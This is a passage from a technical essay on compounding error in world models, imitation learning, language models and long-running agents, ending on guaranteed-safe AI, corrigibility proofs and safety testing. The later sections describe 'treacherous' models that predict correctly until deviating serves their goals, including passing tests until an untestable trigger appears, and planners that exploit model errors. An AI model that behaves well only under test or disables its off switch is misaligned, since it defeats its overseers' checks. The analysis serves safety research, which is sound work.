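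The proof compares the rollout with a hybrid that follows the real system for H − 1 steps and takes the last step with the model. The hybrid's last step starts from real states, so it adds an error of at most ε. The rollout's last step starts from predicted states, and the model multiplies the gap between these and the real ones by at most L. Repeating the argument for every step gives the sum. The hybrid can instead follow the model for H − 1 steps and take the last step in the real system. The real system then multiplies the gap by at most its own L, so the bound can use either the model's L or the real system's, whichever is smaller.

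The version with the model's L requires the one-step error to be small only in states that the real system reaches, where a developer can collect data. The version with the world's L requires it to be small in the states that the model predicts, some of which may never occur. So a real system that damps disturbances gives little protection against a model that is badly wrong outside its data. The theorem also assumes a fixed plan. If a policy reacts to the state, its reactions count towards L, which is how an imitator can destabilise a stable system.

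For predicted value, Asadi and colleagues derived the bound

|V − V̂| ≤ γKε/((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

where K is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. They state it for L below 1/2, but the underlying sum converges whenever γL is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and Kε = 0.001, the bound is 0.9 for L = 0.9, 9.9 for L = 1 and 990 for L = 1.01. The error in value is thus roughly linear in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) if the system damps errors, and quadratic if it merely preserves them, as in the simulation lemma.

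Both bounds are tight for deterministic linear systems with linear rewards. Elsewhere, a single L can greatly overestimate the error because it describes the worst pair of states. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid with obstacles, where L is 2. If two robots on neighbouring squares receive the same command, a wall can stop one while the other moves away, doubling the distance between them. The distance can't double a hundred times in a row on a small grid, but the formula allows for it. In robotics, contact has a similar effect, since a tiny difference in position determines whether a gripper touches a cup or misses it.

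### Short rollouts from real states

The standard remedy of the late 2010s was to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separated the length of a rollout from the length of the task. Its algorithm collects real experience, picks states from anywhere in it, and runs the model for only k steps from each. The policy learns from many of these short rollouts, so an error has at most k steps to grow, even in a task of a thousand steps.

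Short branches have a cost of their own, because the starting states come from an older policy. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the new policy's actions and the old one's. Let ε_m be the model's average total variation error in the states the new policy reaches, at whichever step this is largest. After collecting terms, the bound that Janner and colleagues proved on the error in the policy's return is

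2R_max · [γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

where R_max is here the largest reward for one step. Extending the branch from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first term by γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the second by ε_m/(1 − γ). Using the model at all therefore improves the bound only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π. At γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π, and 11 steps if it is nine tenths.

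A more cautious version of the bound, with no assumption about how well the model generalises, is always tightest at k = 0. So Janner and colleagues measured how well models generalise. Model error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it rose more slowly for models trained on more data.

In their experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the branches from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step branches kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them gave worse policies than shorter rollouts did, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The researchers also replayed a real 450-step hopping sequence 1,000 times in the model. The spread of predictions grew, and the regular hopping motion gradually became unrecognisable.

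This remedy suits training, where real experience can keep supplying new starting states. It's less useful for predicting safety at step 1,000 of a deployment, because nobody has the real state at step 985 to start from.

### Long rollouts that stop when the models disagree

Recent work has made much longer rollouts usable. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained policies from recorded data alone. Methods for this setting usually combine short rollouts with a penalty for unfamiliar actions. Without the penalty, short rollouts rely heavily on a learned estimate of later rewards that tends to be too high. A rollout of H steps adds this estimate, weighted by γ^H, to its H predicted rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the weight is 0.90 after 10 steps but only 0.007 after 500, so a longer rollout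 depends less on the estimate and more on predicted rewards.

To keep those predictions usable, Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 models and used one of them for each rollout. A rollout stops when the models' predictions of the next state differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. They also added layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a fixed overall size. This puts a fixed limit on the predicted change in the state at each step, so the predicted state's distance from its starting point can grow at most in proportion to H. A prediction within that distance can still be wrong.

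Normalisation was tested on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, over 200 rollouts with no disagreement limit. Models without it typically diverged after about 10 steps. With it, the predicted states stayed bounded and errors grew much more slowly. In most tasks that could last 1,000 steps, the longest training rollouts reached between 256 and 1,000 steps.

Rollout length mattered more than ensemble size. Across 12 locomotion datasets, the average normalised score was 80.1 with the full method, 71.6 with 20 models and 65.9 with five. It fell to 22.5 when rollouts stopped at a stricter limit, which a tenth of the recorded situations would exceed. These scores measure the trained policies, not the accuracy of the rollouts. Short rollouts failed mainly because value was overestimated, so the result doesn't show that errors had stopped accumulating.

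The method did poorly on robot mazes that combine frequent contact with data from a narrow range of situations, scoring 28.8 on average against 64.9 for the best competing model-based method. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing the policies in the true environment. This is common practice in such comparisons, but a developer who can't safely run a policy in reality can't choose settings this way.

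### Training on predicted states

In ordinary training, a world model predicts each next state from a real one. During a rollout, it predicts from its own earlier predictions, so its inputs can differ from those it was trained on. An imitator trained only on its demonstrator's states has the same problem. The obvious response is to feed the model its own predictions during training.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) with latent world models, which predict a compressed representation of the camera images instead of the images themselves. Training starts with a short window of real states, which the model's own predictions gradually replace until none remain. At every stage, the model has to predict what happens next in the recordings.

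This resembles DAgger, in which a demonstrator can say what to do in the state the learner has reached. Here, though, nobody can record what would follow from a slightly wrong imagined state, so the model learns to predict the next real state instead, which in effect teaches it to return to the recorded path.

The researchers compared three versions of the model on 10 robot recordings held out of training. Each version received the same starting images and actions and predicted 100 steps ahead, five steps at a time. The researchers decoded the predictions into images and compared them with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, where 10 decibels (dB) correspond to a tenfold difference in mean squared error.

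| Training | Last prediction | Average over the rollout | Success of a policy trained in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real states only | 15.53 dB | 18.51 dB | 61.4% |
| Own predictions, scored at the end of each window | 23.84 dB | 25.65 dB | 68.0% |
| Own predictions, scored throughout each window | 25.22 dB | 27.90 dB | 71.2% |

The best version's advantage at the last prediction corresponds to a mean squared error about nine times smaller. In every version, though, the last prediction was 1.8 to 3.0 dB worse than the average. Training the model on its own predictions made it much more accurate, but its predictions still deteriorated. Ten recordings are a small sample, and the two columns of image scores aren't enough to tell whether the error grew linearly or exponentially.

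### Following a false fact

The difference between a rollout and reality includes both errors carried over from earlier steps and new ones. Researchers can separate the two by introducing a known error and tracking its effect on later steps. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models that describe the state of a simulated company in text and predict its cash, subscribers, corporate customers' seats and open issues.

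One study compared two ways of predicting several steps ahead. A recursive model writes a new description of the state after each action and reads it back before predicting the next step. The other model reads the starting description and all the planned actions at once, and lists the changes each action will cause. An ordinary program applies these changes, so the model never reads its own predicted states.

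The planted error was a made-up loss of $5,000 a week. At each of ten horizons, the researchers measured how far it lowered a score out of 100. The recursive model's score fell by between 8 and 14 points, with no clear trend across horizons. The drop was 8.0 points at one step, 11.3 at five and 12.0 at ten. The non-recursive model's score fell by 1.7 points on average and by almost nothing at ten steps. Extra training explains some of its smaller drop, but an early version still lost only 5.4 points on average. An irrelevant false statement had almost no effect on either type of model.

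A false fact therefore persisted in the recursive model without growing, which is the pattern behind the quadratic bounds. If new errors arrive at a steady rate, the damage at each step should grow in proportion to the number of steps so far.

Accuracy without planted errors fits this fairly well. On the company task, the recursive model's score fell from 92.2 at one step to 72.2 at ten, or about 2.2 points per step. In a set of text adventure games, a recursive model that worked directly from the game's history predicted the player's score with an average error of 0.22 points after one step, 1.04 after five, 1.87 after ten, 3.04 after 15 and 4.69 after 20. The error stayed close to 0.2 points per step throughout.

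Recursion caused only part of this decline. With the same training, the non-recursive model's score on the company task fell 16 points, from 92.8 to 76.8, while the recursive model's fell 20. Most of the loss would therefore have occurred without recursion, because the distant future is harder to predict. A graph of error against horizon can easily make compounding look more important than it is.

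### Errors that spread through a network

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied models of systems with connected parts, such as a set of AI agents and the tools they call. These models represent each part as a node in a graph and predict its next state from its own current state and its neighbours'. If the connections stay fixed, their bound on rollout error has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, but L depends on the graph as well as the network's weights. In a more densely connected graph, an error in one node can reach more of the others.

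If the model also predicts the connections, errors in nodes and connections can increase each other. Suppose each type of error would shrink by 10% per step on its own, but also adds 20% of its size to the other at each step. If the two errors start out equal, both grow exponentially, by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per step.

The experiments used seven kinds of graph with 50 nodes each, six model designs and rollouts of up to 48 steps. When the connections were fixed, the median squared error for five of the six designs fell sharply over the first few steps and then changed little, although Song and Cai describe error as growing with rollout length. For one design, the median was 0.0018 after one step, 0.0002 after four and 0.0003 after 48. The sixth design was inaccurate from the start.

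Small planted errors also died away, which suggests that the simulated systems themselves damped disturbances. The systems' built-in random noise, which no model could predict, had a variance of 0.0001 per step, so the remaining error was only a few times larger than this noise. The graph in which every node is connected to every other had an estimated L of about 225, high enough to allow enormous growth in error within a few steps, but its error did not grow between steps 4 and 32.

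It is harder to judge whether errors in nodes and connections amplify each other. On graphs whose connections change, models trained on such graphs had about one eleventh the error of models trained with fixed connections. This shows that predicting the connections matters, but not that the two types of error amplify each other. Song and Cai also report that the combined growth factor exceeded both separate ones in all 108 trained models. That follows from the algebra whenever each type of error affects the other at all, so it isn't independent evidence of how fast errors grew.

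### When the cause is something else

When a robot fails late in a task, compounding error may not be the cause. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* tested the recovery training described earlier. It also tested whether extra demonstrations, which cover more of the states that mistakes lead to, would reduce the benefit of having the robot carry out several actions before looking again.

With 100 demonstrations from a scripted demonstrator that needed no memory, the robot did best when it carried out four actions at a time. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best number of actions only slightly. Using demonstrators who relied on memory changed it more. For instance, a person may pause before picking up a table leg, but a robot that sees only its last two camera frames can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it hovers or repeats the same alignment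 until time runs out.

Giving the robot a longer memory largely removed the need to look less often. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that were given 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best policy given two frames. Missing information, a form of misspecification, was the main cause of the short-memory robots' failures, even though those failures looked like gradual drift.

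### Does a language model's accuracy fall as (1 − e)ⁿ?

Language models also read their own output, and they do so for every token. In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this makes long answers unreliable by design. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

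(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens contain no errors is (1 − e)^n. For e = 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. Critics object that the formula treats errors as equally likely at every token, independent of each other and impossible to undo.

As in other chains of steps, the chance of success can decline exponentially even if errors are not independent. The decline requires only that the chance of a first fatal error, given none before it, stays roughly constant from token to token. If that chance fell quickly enough, for example as 0.1/t² at token t, the chance of success would never drop below about 84%, however long the answer.

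*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei, 2025) argues that errors are not equally likely everywhere but concentrate in key tokens where the model makes a real decision, about 5% to 10% of the total, while the rest are largely predictable from what precedes them. Concentration alone does not make long answers more reliable. Suppose that 50 tokens in 1,000 are decisive and each has an error rate of 0.02, which keeps the average at 0.001. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, almost the same as when errors are spread evenly. Long answers are more reliable if the errors elsewhere are harmless, or if the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text.

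The assumption that errors can't be undone is the weakest of the three. A model can correct a wrong intermediate result before giving its final answer. Suppose it goes wrong with probability 0.001 per token and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.1 per token. In the long run it is wrong about 1% of the time, whether it writes a thousand tokens or a million. LeCun's formula describes a system that can't recover, as with the ditch in the imitation example.

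### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Errors can also make further errors more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found in their running-total task. To isolate this effect, they inserted chosen proportions of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at a later turn. In models that answered without long reasoning, including larger ones, accuracy fell as the proportion of wrong answers rose. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record contained no wrong answers, so part of the drop came from length alone.

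Experiments published in November 2025 found a sharper failure in repetitive tasks, such as replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule. The models' chance of getting the whole sequence right stayed high up to a certain length and then suddenly dropped. If a model performed each repetition equally well, that chance would decline exponentially with length. The fitted accumulation factors were between 1.003 and 1.10.

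Such a factor can make the chance of success drop abruptly. If the error rate starts at ε and each step multiplies it by f, the expected number of errors in n steps is x = ε(fⁿ − 1)/(f − 1), the same expression as in the Lipschitz bound. The chance of a sequence with no errors is about e^(−x). With ε = 0.0001 and f = 1.10, this chance falls from 90% at step 49 to 10% at step 81. If the error rate stayed at 0.0001, it would fall from 90% at about step 1,050 to 10% at about step 23,000.

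Models also struggled with long procedures in less repetitive tasks. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow detailed instructions and produce structured outputs of about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, for example by extracting a table from a web page. Openly available models typically failed at 2,000 tokens and GPT-4o deteriorated markedly at 8,000, although all the models could accept much longer texts. Current models are far stronger, so these lengths are out of date. The study compared final accuracy at different lengths, which can't show whether early mistakes caused later ones.

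### Failure rates over hours of work

For agents that work for hours, researchers can measure how failures increase with the time a task would take a person. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, examined results on software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He found that the results fitted well with a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a person. In this model, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

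This is the (1 − e)ⁿ law with minutes in place of tokens, but the architecture does not fix the error rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that the length of task AI systems complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If a 27-hour task took 100,000 tokens, a 50% success rate would mean about seven fatal errors per million tokens. LeCun's formula can therefore hold without setting a useful limit on length, as long as e keeps falling.

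Even if an agent's failure rate were constant, it would be highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than those it completes half the time. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 27-hour half-life would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours, 99% on tasks of 23 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of a little over two minutes. These figures extrapolate far from the middle of the fitted curve, where nearly all the evidence lies.

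A good fit across many tasks also doesn't show that the failure rate is constant within each task. If some tasks are easy for an agent and others are hopeless, it fails the hopeless ones whatever their length, so the average curve reflects the mix of tasks. An agent that often makes mistakes and corrects them could produce the same curve as one that rarely makes any, because the data include only whether each attempt succeeded.

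### Which growth laws fit

No single law fits all these results. How an error affects later steps explains more of the difference between them than whether the system is a world model or a language model.

| System | Measured pattern | Effect of an earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| Graph models with fixed connections | Error falls, then stays nearly flat | Fades |
| Recursive text models | Error at each step grows roughly linearly | Persists at about the same size |
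| Robot models without normalisation | Predictions diverge after about 10 steps | Grows |
| Language models without long reasoning, running totals | Error rate rises with length | Makes new errors more likely |
| Language models with long reasoning, running totals | Planted mistakes do not lower accuracy | Little or none |
| Agents on long software tasks | Roughly constant failure rate per minute of human work | Not measured |

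Treating errors as independent is thus a reasonable first approximation for agents' overall success rates, but it describes what happens inside a run poorly. Models sometimes correct their earlier errors and sometimes compound them, and training can change which they do. Normalisation keeps errors in robot models from growing out of control, and long reasoning protects language models from the effects of their own earlier mistakes.

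A developer can find out which case applies by inserting errors and tracking them, as Sinha et al. and Wang et al. did, but the test has to be long enough. An error rate that grows by a factor of 1.003 per step rises by only 16% in 50 steps, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. After 1,000 steps, it is 20 times its starting value.

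## From a small average error to a bound on catastrophe

For imitators, as for world models, a small total variation distance gives only a weak bound on rare events. If a demonstrator causes a disaster once in a million runs, and an imitator's runs are within 0.01 of the demonstrator's, the imitator's chance of disaster is at most

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001

or about 1%, ten thousand times the demonstrator's. An imitator that copies the demonstrator perfectly in 99% of runs and causes the disaster in the rest comes very close to this bound. A more careful demonstrator would barely change it, because nearly all of the 1% comes from the distance.

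Adding recordings shrinks the distance slowly. For a deterministic demonstrator, the earlier bound on the share of runs with any disagreement was log(|Π|/δ)/n. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, 10,000 recordings lower the bound to 0.18%, and lowering it to one in a million would take 18 million recordings.

### Bounds that multiply instead of adding

A ratio bound limits how many times likelier an event can become. Suppose that in every state the imitator is at most e^η times as likely as the demonstrator to choose any given action. The transition probabilities are the same for both, so any run of H steps is at most e^(ηH) times as likely under the imitator. Adding up all the runs that contain a disaster gives

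P(disaster under the imitator) ≤ e^(ηH) · P(disaster under the demonstrator)

The table assumes η = 0.01 and a demonstrator who causes disaster once in a million runs. A ratio limit of e^0.01 implies a total variation distance of at most 0.01 per step. The last column shows the bound from this weaker, additive condition.

| Steps | Ratio bound | Additive bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 in a million | 9.6% |
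| 100 | 2.7 in a million | 63% |
| 500 | 0.015% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | over 99.99% |

The ratio bound is far better for short runs, but it grows exponentially and rules nothing out after about 1,380 steps. To keep the risk below twice the demonstrator's for 1,000 steps, η would have to be under 0.0007.

Ratio bounds are also much harder to establish. If the demonstrator takes a dangerous action once in a million visits to some state and the imitator takes it once in a thousand, the total variation distance is about 0.001, but the ratio is 1,000. To bound the ratio, a developer would need accurate probability estimates for actions that hardly ever appear in the recordings, and would need to show that the imitator never takes an action the demonstrator never takes.

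### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

An imitator can avoid guessing about rare actions by asking the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. At every step it does the following:

1. Update the weights according to how well each model predicted the actions that the demonstrator chose.
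2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator keeps two models. The true one gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. The demonstrator answers "right" 30% of the time, so the total probability of going right is 0.33, which is 1.1 times the demonstrator's.

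In general, the imitator's own probability of taking an action never exceeds the demonstrator's, as long as the true model is among those kept. If the imitator queries the demonstrator with probability θ, the answers can raise the action's total probability to at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. Over a whole run, an event can become at most e^(Σθ) times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, where Σθ is the sum of the query probabilities along the run. This is a ratio bound with θ in place of η, and it is useful if the imitator soon stops needing to ask.

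In a small simulation, it did. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, each of whom would leave if they noticed that the recommendations no longer followed their preferences. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. There were 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and about 12,300 of the steps in a run brought a request. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any of them.

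### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight on the true model and |A| the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays among those kept for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also proved that the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities, over an unlimited lifetime, is at most

S = |A|(24/w + 12)/α³

The imitator may go on asking for ever, but less and less often. Finally, let p be the probability that the demonstrator would cause some bad event within t steps. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model among those kept throughout, is at most about

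t²S / (log(t²S/(27p)))³

The exact formula has a small correction inside the cube. The bound goes to zero as p does, but slowly, shrinking only as fast as the cube of a logarithm grows. With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.05 and a hundred steps, S is 960,000, and the full formula gives a bound below 1 only if p is below about 10⁻⁹²⁰. The imitator may also drop the true model with probability up to α/w, here 10%, and the bound doesn't cover those runs.

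Lowering α makes that loss less likely but raises S. If α is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the chance of losing the true model is at most one in a million, but S is about 10²¹, so the limit on queries doesn't constrain runs shorter than 10²¹ steps. These formulas are probably very loose. For the travel agency, with equal prior weights, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The proofs assume very little about the environment. Its behavior can depend on the whole history, and it never has to restart, whereas earlier theory let the learner try again after each episode. But the proofs require the true demonstrator to be on the list of models, so they don't cover misspecification, and developers must estimate w well enough to set α far below it. The result on bad events also requires an action to have the same effect no matter who chose it.

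### Objections to the imitation theorem

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the paper, led to a long discussion of "treacherous" models. These hypotheses amount to agents with their own goals, and they predict the demonstrator correctly until a false prediction would serve those goals.

One commenter objected that the number of queries would grow as 1/w if each wrong model erred at a different decision, because each query would then eliminate only one model. For realistic models, w might be smaller than 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen agreed about the worst case and added that the paper's bound was even worse, but he thought the case far-fetched. He expected many of the wrong models to err together early on, so that each query would remove a large share of them. Later, the important quantity is the weight of the treacherous models relative to the true one.

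The two disagreed about that ratio. The commenter argued that if models are a trillion bits long, the right one might easily need 100 more bits than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰. Cohen guessed that the right one would be shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. But a program can be shorter than its own subroutine if it generates that subroutine while running, so Cohen's argument is inconclusive.

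Another commenter described how α could be too large. With 10¹⁰ equally weighted models and α = 10⁻⁴, the imitator keeps only 10⁴ of them, and the true model is almost certainly not among them. If all the others turn treacherous at the same moment, they agree with each other and the imitator never asks. Cohen's answer was to make α small enough. The theorem already requires α to be small relative to w, and here α/w is a million. A developer who doesn't know w may still set α too large.

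The post's critics also pointed out that training a neural network by local search produces one model instead of a weighted list of models. Training several networks from different starting points gives something like a list, but the networks may share errors. Cohen accepted this point and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. He thought the imitator's risk could probably be held to 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, but he had not proved it. In some proposals, a person works with the help of imitators, and a new imitator then learns to copy the whole team. Cohen expected the bounds to chain together over many such rounds, but to grow.

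### Low stakes and high stakes

It takes a lot of work to avoid even the first mistake, and some tasks don't require that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes low-stakes settings, in which a small number of bad decisions can't do much harm, from high-stakes ones, in which a single decision can be catastrophic. In a low-stakes setting, developers can let a system act, look at what it did and keep retraining it on recent cases. They need its average performance to be good over time, and they can measure that as they go.

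Ruling out mistakes entirely can be much harder than limiting their number. Suppose the demonstrator might be following any of a million deterministic rules. If a learner discards rules that turn out wrong and follows the majority of the rest, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. It therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs, or at most 1,900 if corrections arrive 100 steps late. A learner that must never make a mistake can act only when all the remaining rules agree, and must otherwise query the demonstrator. Each query might eliminate only one rule, so it may need 999,999 queries.

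DAgger suits low-stakes settings for the same reason, since it learns from the mistakes of an imperfect policy. Whether the stakes are low depends on both the task and how quickly people find and fix errors. A wrong entry in a ledger does little harm if an auditor catches it that evening, but a thousand such entries may bankrupt a firm that checks its books once a year.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

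When the stakes are high, some researchers hope to prove a system safe before it acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI system meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

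The result is a theorem about the world model. If the model of a road contains no ice, a proof that a car always stops in time doesn't apply on an icy road. To carry the guarantee over to reality, suppose that the system provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least

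(1 − ε)^n

This is again the single-event version of the simulation lemma. With a per-step error of ε = 0.001, even a perfect proof therefore gives only 37% confidence over 1,000 steps.

A model can also allow for a range of outcomes. Human behaviour is too complex to predict exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Variation within the set then no longer counts as a model error. But small uncertainties can still add up inside the proof. If each step can add a centimetre of error to a robot's position, then after a hundred steps the verifier must check every position within a metre of the predicted one. If the dynamics also amplify errors, the range grows exponentially and the verifier will probably find no proof.

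Another safeguard is to check the model's assumptions while the system runs. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, when monitors detect conditions that the model doesn't cover, the car switches to a backup system with a more modest specification and weaker assumptions. This limits how long a model error can cause harm, if the monitors detect it in time for the backup to help. Detecting ice only when the car starts to slide may be too late.

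It is unclear whether anyone can build a good enough model for more general AI systems. In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, one critic gave the example of an AI system that writes software. To approve its programs, the world model must distinguish safe code from code with a hidden vulnerability. That might take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has, and a cautious model that couldn't distinguish them would have to reject every program. A defender of the plan replied that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification. For example, engineers prove cryptographic protocols secure without modelling the people who use them. The reply is convincing for narrow properties such as "this program never sends data outside this channel", but almost anything in the world could affect a broad property such as "nobody comes to harm".

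### How planning selects for errors

The formula (1 − ε)^n applies only if ε describes the model's errors along the plan that the system will carry out. Tests on past data measure the model's errors on that data, and searching the model for a good plan can make the two sets of errors very different in size.

Suppose a model's predicted score is wrong for one in 10,000 randomly chosen plans. A planning program uses the model to compare 100,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score. On average, ten of the scores will be wrong. If the errors make bad plans look excellent, for example because the model omits a wall and a route through it looks like a short cut, the program will almost certainly choose a wrongly scored plan. The error rate for the chosen plan is then close to 100%, even though it is 0.01% for a random plan.

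Smaller errors have a similar effect. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be too high by 3.2 standard deviations on average, rising to 4.9 with a million plans. A planner that compares more plans therefore needs a more accurate model to give the same assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about safety specifications. A measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

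One remedy is to demand accuracy on every plan the program might choose. By the union bound, if the chance of misjudging each of 100,000 plans is at most one in ten million, the chance of misjudging any of them is at most 1%. Another remedy is to test the chosen plan with fresh evidence. That works once, but if the program makes a new plan each time one fails, the test becomes part of the search. If the test misses one bad plan in 1,000, the chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 tests of bad plans is 63%.

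### Carrying errors through a proof of corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designed a reward function for such systems and proved how errors in learning and planning affect its guarantees. The reward is a weighted sum of five parts: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a violation of the safety terms.

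In a single round, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the errors. Here failure means acting without approval, shutting down unprompted, lying or doing something irreversible. Over H rounds with discount factor γ, the bound becomes

P(any failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) · C · (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^(−(H−1)))

Here ε_plan is how far the system's expected total reward falls short of the best possible, ε_model is the largest error in the learned reward for a round, and C depends on the gaps between the weights.

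The bound grows linearly with the errors but exponentially with the number of rounds. Replacing a failure in round t with the right action improves the discounted total by at least γ^t times a safety margin in the runs where the failure occurs. If the planner is within ε of the best total, the average improvement is at most ε, so the probability of that failure is at most ε/(γ^t × margin). Discounting reduces the loss from late failures, so a nearly optimal planner may commit them often. Adding these bounds over all rounds gives the series in the formula.

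The margin must also exceed any loss that the correction could cause in later rounds. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist only if γ is below one third, at best, and proposes clipping the rewards when γ is larger. Taken together, the paper's conditions are stricter than that. If b is the largest possible later loss, the four safety weights must exceed 2b, b, b and b, so their sum must exceed 5b. But b is at least 2γ/(1 − γ) times that sum, and both conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/11. With γ that small, the series adds up to more than 2.5 billion after ten rounds. If clipping made the theorem apply at γ = 0.99, the series would add up to 171 after a hundred rounds and 2.3 million after a thousand.

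Here too, the paper's abstract describes rewards learned to a small mean squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the error to be small after every possible history. A system could have a small average error and still have a badly wrong reward in the one situation where it has an incentive to disable the off switch.

The theorem also covers a gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the failures occurs, the probability that the loss ever exceeds λ is at most e^(−λ²/(2H)). For λ = 0.5 and H = 100 rounds, this bound is 99.9%, which rules out almost nothing. A developer would get a better bound from the single-round theorem if its conditions could be met again in every round. The total failure probability would then grow at most in proportion to H.

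### How many tests it takes

A developer without a proof can try to show by testing that failures are rare. Suppose the risk of catastrophe has to stay below 1 in 1,000 over a run of 1,000 steps. By the union bound, it is enough for the risk at each step to be below ε = 0.001/1,000, or one in a million. If the true risk were that high, n independent test steps would all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05, so

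n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε = 3 million

Three million steps without a failure would be enough. If one step fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total. Testing whole runs takes the same number of steps, because about 3,000 successful runs of 1,000 steps each show that the risk per run is below 1 in 1,000. Whole runs are better because they include the situations that the system's own actions lead to, and only the runs have to be independent, not the steps within them. For a risk of one in a million per run, the developer would need 3 million successful runs, or 3 billion steps.

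Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. One could conclude that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. This is only probable, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still pass such a test 37% of the time. They add that the result may stop being true if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

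The arithmetic holds only if the tests resemble real use. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter argued that n test runs reduce the risk to about 1/n even for a treacherous model, as long as it can't tell tests from deployment. Another replied that the model may be able to tell. It could pass any number of tests by behaving well until it sees a signal that no tester can produce, such as the factors of a 2,048-bit number that nobody has yet factored.

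Redundancy can reduce the number of tests needed below three million if the safeguards fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two independent safeguards each fail at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two safeguards that each miss one case in 1,000 would then both miss one in a million, and 3,000 successful tests of each would be enough to support the one-in-1,000 figures. But if the same unusual input defeats both, the combined rate could still be one in 1,000. To show by testing alone that they fail together less than once in a million cases, a developer would again need 3 million tests.

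## Proofs that approximate a neural network piece by piece

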